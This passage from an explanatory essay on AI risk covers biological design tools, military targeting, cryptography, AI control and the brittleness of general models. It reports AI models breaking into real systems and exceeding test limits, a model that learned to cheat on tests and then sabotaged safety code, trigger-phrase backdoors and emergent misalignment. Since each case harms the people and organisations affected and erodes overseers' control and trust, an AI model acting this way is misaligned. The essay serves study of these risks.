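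Developers can limit a system's access without making it any less general. Shah and colleagues want developers to train models to do what people intend, but also to prepare for that training to fail. They would treat the AI like an employee who might be working against the company, restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. A system that is good at finding security flaws might get around the restrictions. Generality still affects the risk indirectly. A system that can do more kinds of work is more useful with more access and less supervision, so companies have a reason to give it both.

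### Why Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people arguing that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, usually avoid the term AGI. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that the term could mean an AI with whatever abilities allowed people to build a civilisation, an AI good enough that people argue about whether it is smarter than they are, or one so good that the argument is over. They prefer to say which they mean. They add that nobody could name the exact day computers began to play chess at a human level, but that this day had passed by the time a computer beat the world champion.

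They use "superhuman AI" for a system that is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, even if people are still better at a few tasks. A "superintelligence" is so far ahead that neither individuals nor groups of people can compete with it in any practically important domain. They think AI could cause human extinction before it reached that level, so their argument does not depend on whether ChatGPT or any later system counts as AGI.

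These terms suit the question of control better than "AGI" does, because they are defined by comparing an AI with the people who would have to stop it. But their definitions still include generality. Yudkowsky and Soares require superhuman AI to have the "spark of generality" that separates humans from chimpanzees, and to do well across a wide range of difficult tasks. An AI that was superhuman only at hacking and persuasion would not qualify, although those two skills might be enough for it to escape.

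Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that powerful AIs will probably have goals of their own and pursue them stubbornly, because doing so is useful for many kinds of task. If they are right, developers who train a system to complete long and difficult projects may unintentionally train it to behave this way. The main alternative is Drexler's services, which could be extremely capable at limited tasks without having any lasting goal. The disagreement is partly about what customers will want, and an agent that can run a project for months is worth more to many businesses than a service that stops after each task.

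The people trying to stop an AI would have AI of their own. Drexler thought that a well-prepared world with very strong AI security services could withstand even a hostile superintelligent agent. If so, an AI could outperform every human and still fail to escape, provided that people kept control of the systems defending them.

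## Catastrophic harm from narrow systems

An AI that could never escape human control might still contribute to a catastrophe, because people can supply the abilities it lacks. The danger depends on what the system adds to those people's existing abilities.

### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as gene and protein sequences, that help scientists design new ones. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) expected chatbots mainly to give more people access to existing knowledge, and design tools mainly to raise the limit of what experts could make.

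An early demonstration came from chemistry. Fabio Urbina and colleagues used AI to look for new drugs, with software that normally steered them away from toxic molecules. In 2022 they made a trivial change so that it looked for toxic ones instead. Within six hours it proposed about 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. The team made none of them. The program supplied only designs, and many of its predictions might have been wrong. Anyone who wanted to make the molecules would still have needed chemists, ingredients and equipment. Sandbrink adds that a chemical cannot spread from one person to another, which limits the harm that even a very toxic one can do.

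The stakes are higher in biology because pathogens can spread. The US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) examined three harmful uses of specialised tools: designing molecules such as toxins, making existing pathogens more dangerous, and designing a virus from scratch. It concluded that no available tool could design a new virus capable of causing an epidemic. Scientists understand too little about what makes a virus spread and cause disease, and they have too little good data to train a model on.

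A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described a biological AI model that had generated a heavily modified virus. The virus infects bacteria rather than people, so the result does not contradict the National Academies' conclusion about epidemics. But it suggests that the conclusion could go out of date quickly.

Researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading AI biological tools and rated 13 of them "Red", meaning high concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Several of those 13 could help predict which mutations would let a virus evade the immune system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that 61.5% of the high-concern tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. It also cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

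These ratings describe what a tool could contribute, and nobody has shown that one has contributed to an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* points out that someone still has to make a design physically and test whether it works, so the harm depends on people who can run a laboratory. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a RAND study in August treated the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable.

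### Who needs breadth and who needs depth

A chatbot can help with many of the steps around a design, such as planning an experiment, choosing equipment and working out why something failed. This help should matter most to beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates.

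The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without instruction on five tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

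Four people in the chatbot group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either. But the chatbot group tended to get further, and a larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

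The trial is only weak evidence that chatbots are safe. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish. So few people finished that, even if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The models tested are also more than a year old. However, the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one process.

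It is more informative about why the chatbots did not help more. They often recommended the wrong DNA fragments and reagents, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a written test on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. A chatbot's high score on a written test evidently did not make beginners competent in the lab.

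Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reached the more worrying conclusion that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The two findings are compatible because Brent and McKelvey looked at the guidance that models give, while Hong and colleagues looked at what beginners managed to do with such guidance. A user with more skill or persistence than the average student might get more from the same advice.

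Beginners therefore need breadth from the AI, because they lack most of the necessary skills. An experienced team already has people who can plan, buy, build and test, so it may need only depth, which one excellent design tool could supply. Sandbrink's history of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, shows how much the usefulness of such a tool depends on the team. The cult had a trained virologist and tried to make biological weapons but failed, probably because its members lacked practical know-how. A better design would have been little use to them, though it might have helped a state programme with experienced staff.

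Few groups have both the skill and the wish to use a design tool for mass killing. General models could increase that number by operating the tools for people who lack the skill. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, notes that agents can already do some of the work of choosing and running such tools. It warns that agents might also rebuild restricted tools from published papers or get around safeguards inside a tool. In that case, a tester who examined only the agent or only the tool could underestimate what the two can do together.

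### Missile warnings and military targets

A narrow system can also contribute to a catastrophe that nobody wants. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The system was designed only to detect the light of rocket engines, and it gave its alarm the highest level of reliability. It had actually detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle.

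Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellite system was automated but not AI in the modern sense. It was still brittle in the way McCarthy described, because it gave no indication that it was operating under a distribution shift.

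Petrov supplied knowledge that the satellites did not have, including a sense of how unlikely an attack was. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 100,000, and that a warning system gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if the system never misses a real attack, the chance that an alarm is genuine is only about

0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

Such a system would be right on 99.9% of nights, but about 99% of its alarms would be false. Better rocket recognition would help, and so would a person who can consider whether an attack makes sense.

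No harm followed in 1983, and it is hard to say how close the world came to war, because Petrov's superiors would have decided whether to retaliate. The incident still shows that a system connected to nuclear weapons needs little ability to help cause a catastrophe, since the missiles supply the destructive power and the system only has to make a mistake that people believe.

Petrov had a few minutes to doubt the machine, but modern targeting software can leave people less time for each decision. Maven, which Palantir makes for the US military, analyses satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. According to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus, Maven supported almost all the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped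 to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school and its grounds in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline singles out AI, which goes further than the findings. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

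The Pentagon had still not released its review in late November, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. The answer depends largely on what analysts would have done without Maven. If they had worked quickly from the same outdated records, they might have made the same mistake. With several hours to spend on the target, they might have looked for newer images and seen a school. Staff cuts would matter either way, because they removed people who could have supplied what the software lacked.

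AI's part in the deaths at Minab is uncertain, and the deaths fall far below the scale of catastrophic risk. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined an earlier campaign in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the US military introduced Maven's AI there. Shabibi found no evidence that the system had reduced harm. This counts against claims that AI makes strikes more precise, but the increase could have had other causes, such as a change in the number or kind of strikes.

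The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, responded to the Minab strike by tightening its procedures and expanding the use of AI to verify intelligence. This could catch an outdated record if the checking system has newer information, but not if both systems rely on the same old images.

The Minab strike is also an imperfect example of harm from a narrow system. Maven's job was narrow, but the software reportedly used Anthropic's general model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Whether the system counts as narrow depends on whether it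 is classified by its use or by the model it ran on.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages, payments and passwords secret by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The same few methods protect banks, hospitals, governments and private conversations, so a system that was good only at breaking those methods could harm all of them at once.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. They do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics and should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies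 plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The harm is still hypothetical. To cause it, an attacker would have to learn of a weakness, turn it into a practical attack and obtain data worth decrypting. OpenAI and Anthropic say there is no immediate threat to the public, and they have not published the methods or named the algorithms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

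Official descriptions of the danger differ. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be accurate. An attack that is impractical today could still threaten information that must stay secret for decades, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

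### When general models produce the specialist results

The companies that found these weaknesses are best known for general models. One could therefore reply to everything above that if the strongest specialist abilities now come from general systems, anyone who watches those systems closely will also see the most dangerous specialist abilities as they appear.

The joint statement gives no details of the unreleased models, so we cannot tell from it alone whether they were general. Earlier results are clearer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found in July with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full cipher.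 Neither attack affects any system in use, but both advance a field in which experts had spent years looking for such attacks.

These results are evidence against the prediction by Goldfeder's group that specialised models will outperform general ones, at least in mathematics. A plausible reason is that finding an attack requires several skills, including reading the literature, proving theorems and writing code to test ideas. A general model can use all of them on one problem.

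The reply is weaker in biology, where the leading design tools are still models trained on biological data. The boundary between narrow and general systems is also less clear there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts some biological models as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to a wide variety of tasks within biology, although they have very little breadth outside it.

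A dangerous result can spread without the general system that produced it. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone with the code can check that it works. The code is a very narrow program. A thief who obtained similar code for attacking a widely used cipher would not need the model that discovered the attack. Closely supervising general models would help before such a discovery, but afterwards people would have to protect the result itself.

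According to the blog post, a computer can check a formal proof of a subtler result, such as the one about AES, but an expert often still has to check that it proves the right statement. This slows down honest researchers more than it would an attacker, who can try the attack and see whether it works.

### AI research as a specialised ability

A system that was good only at AI research might be enough to start I. J. Good's chain of machines that design better machines, even if it could not translate a letter or advise a patient. People could use it to build a general model if they supplied the chips and electricity and decided to train it.

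Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), raised a related concern when OpenAI announced its o3 model. He wrote that the results underlined the need to understand how AI companies' growing use of AI might affect the speed of AI development. How large the effect could be depends on how much of the work the AI can do. If it does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

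1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose the AI is 100 times as fast as people at whatever it can do.

| Share of the work the AI can do | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 2 times |
| 90% | About 9 times |
| 99% | About 50 times |

A system that could only write code might do little to speed up research, because people would still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. A very large speed-up requires an AI that can do nearly every part of the research, including the parts that are hard to check. This is a kind of breadth, though within one profession. Computing time could also remain a bottleneck, however capable the AI is.

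This route might not lead to harm, and any harm would come from the systems that the research produced. Developers also have little reason to build a narrow AI researcher from scratch, since they already have general models that can program and do mathematics. But if someone did build one, it would not count as general AI under a definition based on breadth. The definition would apply only once the next system existed, leaving people less opportunity to prepare.

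### Which routes a definition by generality misses

A definition based on generality misses misuse by people who already have the broad range of skills that the AI lacks. The main example is a skilled team using a specialised design tool, which a law covering only general models would also miss. The definition better captures misuse by beginners, who depend on the AI for most of the steps, although the chatbots of mid-2025 did not help them enough to make a clear difference.

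It also misses accidents in systems that people have connected to something powerful. The Soviet satellites would have been just as narrow if they had been watching for forest fires, but a false alarm would have been far less dangerous. In cases like this, the danger depends on what the system is connected to and whether anyone has the time and knowledge to question it.

Generality matters most for loss of control, but even there the definition can miss an early stage, such as a specialised AI researcher or a collection of narrow services that work together. For misuse, Hong and colleagues used a more direct measure than any generality score. They compared what a particular group of people could do with and without the AI, and a tester could make the same comparison for a team of experts with a single design tool.

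## General systems that remain brittle

The leading AI models of 2026 can do a wide range of work, but nobody can reliably predict where they will fail. In June the testing group METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. Yet it occasionally misunderstood subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably run an advanced research project for several weeks.

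Unreliability could make a general model safer, because the model would probably fail to carry out a long plan to escape human control. It could also make the model more dangerous, because its mistakes surprise the people who depend on it.

### Limited ability as a safeguard

An AI that fails at one step in a hundred will probably fail at a 100-step plan if it gets only one attempt. Limits like this matter a great deal in current risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models might be misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions, and might cause a catastrophe as a result. Anthropic rated this risk as low. It had previously rated it as very low, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

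Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the new rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

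Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. More access could have changed the verdict in either direction.

If limited ability is the main safeguard, it will weaken as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) cited limited capabilities as a reason for judging the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk to be low for the same reason, although the models could do far more. This time METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

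Developers also have strong commercial reasons to remove this safeguard, because customers want models that are reliable over long projects. The same reliability would help a misaligned model carry out a long plan, and alignment is not guaranteed to improve as quickly as reliability.

### Failures without warning

Unreliability protects people only from plans that need many steps to succeed. A single mistake can still do harm, and testing may not reveal it.

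In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations.

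If the chance of such behaviour was nine in 43 on each run, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a failure occurs only once in 1,000 runs, a tester would have about a 61% chance of missing it even after 500 runs. A model that people used a million times a day would still produce about 1,000 such failures daily.

Failures can also be hard to find after they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth later, in transcripts it had overlooked. A subsequent scan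 of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Those four cases are weak evidence that Claude was inclined to break rules, because people made the original mistake. They are better evidence about distribution shift, since the models' hacking skills worked on real systems but the assumption that made it acceptable to use them was false.

Improving a system can even make accidents more common if people respond by checking it less. Suppose a program makes a serious mistake in 10% of cases, and staff check 99% of its work and catch every mistake in the work they check. Only 0.1% of cases then go wrong. If a better version makes serious mistakes in 1% of cases but staff check only half of its work, 0.5% of cases go wrong, five times as many as before. The risk of accidents may therefore be highest when a system is reliable enough that people check it less but still makes enough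 serious mistakes to need close checking.

### Predictable up to a known difficulty

A system is much easier to use safely if people know which tasks it will fail. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) argues that generality can help people predict these failures, but that it also adds risks.

As in Hernández-Orallo's later measure, a highly general agent solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and almost nothing beyond it. A more general system can go wrong in more ways, so developers have to check more kinds of task before they can promise that it is safe. Capability adds a different problem, because a person less skilled than the system cannot fully predict how it will solve a hard task and so may not foresee the side effects. But generality also makes a system predictable. If it solves everything up to difficulty 6, an operator can give it tasks up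 to difficulty 5 and leave the rest to people. Burden and Hernández-Orallo suggest that developers could define a "safe area" for a system in this way.

Today's chatbots have no level on any ordinary scale of difficulty below which they reliably succeed. Mythos 5, a broad system, solved some of METR's hardest tasks but still misread instructions, so an operator could not assume that it would succeed at every easier task.

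### A grid with pits

Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate the argument with an agent on a grid of squares. One square contains a goal, and others may contain pits. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right. It succeeds if it reaches the goal before its steps run out, and it can never leave a pit.

The difficulty of a grid is 1 minus the chance that an agent moving at random would reach the goal. If random moves succeed 30% of the time, the difficulty is 0.7. Risk is the chance of falling into a pit.

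They also measure "control", which here means how consistently the agent behaves. It is calculated from entropy, a measure of how widely the agent's time is spread over different squares:

Control = highest possible entropy − entropy of the squares the agent visits

On a grid of 16 squares, the highest possible entropy is 4 bits. An agent that spends equal time in every square reaches that maximum, so its control is 0. An agent that always divides its time equally between the same four squares has an entropy of 2 bits, so its control is 2 bits. An agent's overall control is the average over the grids where it is very likely to succeed.

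Burden and Hernández-Orallo claim that more control means less risk, because an agent that keeps to a successful route is less likely to wander into a pit. Their position paper argues for this claim without testing any agents, and the argument leaves out the grids where the agent fails. One of their examples is an agent that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid, because the goal was usually there in training. If this agent always moves straight up, it has high control and rarely meets a pit on grids with the goal at the top. But it will fall into a pit every time on a grid with the goal at the bottom and a row of pits at the top. These failures don't lower its control score, which is averaged only over the grids where it succeeds.

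They accept that consistent behaviour is reassuring only if the agent's goals are safe. The marching agent, for example, consistently aims for the wrong place.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe an agent very like this one in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained it on many computer-generated levels of CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

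They then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the agent had no reason to learn one goal rather than the other.

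A second game shows that the problem is not limited to places. The agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

The usual measure of robustness, the lowest average score over a set of conditions, does not distinguish these failures from ordinary incompetence. An agent that skilfully runs past the coin and one that falls into the first hole both score zero. The difference matters if the agent has power in the real world, because after an incompetent agent would have stopped, a skilful one carries on towards something that nobody wanted.

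There is also a reason to expect ability to become robust before goals do. Training quickly corrects an agent that cannot jump, because it loses reward on almost every level. An agent with the wrong goal loses reward only on levels where that goal and the right one lead to different places, so training that contains no such levels never corrects it.

Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of CoinRun's training levels made the failure much less common. This remedy was simple, but they knew which difference to vary. A developer who trains a general model would have to guess in which of a vast number of possible situations the intended goal and some unintended one might lead to different behavior.

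The CoinRun agent was also very small and could not read. A chatbot can follow an instruction to "get the coin wherever it is", so it should be less likely to make this mistake. However, it also learned to follow instructions through training, and that tendency can fail in new conditions too.

### Training that spreads too far

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* how easily a narrow change can overturn a general model's good behaviour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 new examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw.

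They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful, including dangerous advice and arguments that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the modified model gave harmful answers about 6% of the time.

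Three comparisons help to explain the result:

- A model that they trained on secure code did not give harmful answers, so extra training on code was not the cause.
- A third model learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the flaws for a computer security class. It almost never gave harmful answers, so the flawed code alone was not the cause either. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.
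- A fourth model wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular trigger phrase. It gave harmful answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent.

The last comparison is the most worrying for testers, because a tester who did not know the phrase would have seen only good behavior. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists misalignment that appears only in certain contexts among the problems that may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

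Later research supports the idea that the training changed the model's general character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of activity inside affected models that is associated with morally bad characters in the training text. Strengthening this pattern in a normal model made it give harmful answers, and weakening it in an affected model made such answers less common. On this account, the model has learned from the internet what malicious characters are like, and training on insecure code makes it act more like one of them.

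A second explanation is that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave well. They succeeded only by adding a penalty for any change in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training favoured misbehaviour across subjects, which fitted the examples more efficiently and was more stable. The two explanations fit together, since a model that already represents malicious characters needs only a small change to become more like one.

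The effect can also arise without anyone choosing harmful examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tests. The model then misbehaved in other ways, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This fits the comparison with the security class, because in both cases the behaviour no longer implied bad intentions.

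Broad transfer let a fault in one area of GPT-4o spread to all the others. A system that learned each skill separately would have learned only to write insecure code, yet a definition of general AI that rewards transfer would rank GPT-4o above it.

Transfer can also help repair the damage. OpenAI's researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. This is encouraging for a developer who notices the problem, but a criminal with a copy of the weights would have no reason to repair the model.

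### Consistent errors and random errors

Even the model that Betley's group trained on insecure code gave harmless answers most of the time, so it might be too inconsistent to carry out a harmful plan. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the usual fears about superintelligence assume it would be "supercoherent", pursuing one wrong goal in everything it did. But people, apparently the most intelligent animals, change their minds and undermine their own plans, and Sohl-Dickstein suggested that AI might be a similar "hot mess".

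Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this suggestion into a measurement. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. The study defines incoherence as variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

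For programming problems, the researchers scored each software test as 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed.

| Share of attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, 500 programming problems, and questions about AI safety. On one question about being disconnected, which they chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

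The clearest result is that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so to control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Errors in the longer half were more incoherent, though accuracy was about the same.

On easy questions, errors were more consistent in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones, but on the hardest questions they were about as consistent or less so, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

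Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, so averaging ten cut it to about a tenth. This is of little use to an agent that acts in the world, because it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue a badly chosen goal that developers rewarded, and they want more research on that problem.

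### How much the hot mess result proves

The most important objection is that a model's errors can be mostly random even when it makes very few of them. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is almost 1, yet it hardly ever makes mistakes. An AI that reliable could still be able to defeat humanity.

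The table shows the same problem. For a single software test, incoherence always equals the share of attempts that pass, so a model that improves from 50% to 90% gets a higher incoherence score. A model that never passes because it cannot do the task scores 0, the same as one that fails on purpose every time. RobertM makes a related point about the small trained models, whose consistent errors came from a lack of ability rather than a tendency to pursue the wrong goal.

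Emergent misalignment would also count as mostly random under this measure. If a model gives a harmful answer to a question in 20% of attempts, its incoherence on that question is 0.8. But although the answers vary between attempts, the harmful ones share a cause, the change in the model's character, and Betley's group could make them far more frequent with a trigger phrase.

One of the study's researchers replied in the comments on RobertM's post and accepted that the team's blog post had been hasty and had overstated some implications. The team revised it, but the researcher defended the main argument, saying that companies work hard to reduce the total number of errors and nobody is deliberately changing the mix of bias and variance. If a powerful model still makes some errors, the researcher argued, inconsistent ones are better because they are less likely to add up to a plan that lasts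 for months. If a model secretly worked towards its own goal, the resulting errors would show up as bias.

That last point is true only if the tests give the model a chance to pursue its goal. A model that planned to misbehave only when it controlled a power station would answer a science quiz normally. The study used tasks with known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

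Even the result about longer reasoning has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that a short argument may support only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a long one can make almost any of them seem plausible. If so, the questions would make longer attempts vary more, whichever model answered them. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

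The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the errors of 2025 models were less consistent on longer tasks. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because developers now train models to finish long projects, and a model that can do so must have learned to keep working toward the same goal. For catastrophic risk, the total amount of bias matters more than its share of the error, since thousands of copies of a model with the same consistent fault could all go wrong together.

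### Ability and goals together

A system's ability and its good goals can each be robust or brittle, which gives the four combinations in the table below. The models of 2026 probably fit best in the bottom right, where both are brittle, since they still fail at some long tasks and a little narrow training can overturn their good behaviour. Greater reliability would move them up a row, but only better alignment would move them to the left. If reliability improves first, they will pass through the top right, where ability is robust but good goals are brittle, and loss of control is most likely.

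| | Good goals are robust | Good goals are brittle |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability is robust** | Dependence: people hand over so many decisions that they cannot take them back | Loss of control: the system skilfully pursues a goal that nobody intended, like the CoinRun agent but with real power |
| **Ability is brittle** | Accidents: the system has the right aim but makes a mistake that nobody notices, like MYCIN with cholera | Erratic harm: the system sometimes aims at something harmful and usually fails, but many copies make many attempts |

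## What forecasts and laws count as general AI

Anyone preparing for AI that is both general and reliable needs some idea of when it will arrive and which systems the rules will cover by then. Published forecasts range from this year to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters mean different things by general AI.

*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists several forecasts in a table under the heading "AGI timeline". Elon Musk expected AGI by the end of 2026, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave it about a 28% chance by 2030, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought it was about a decade away. The table has no column for definitions, so a reader cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "AGI".

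### Before 2028 or around 2050

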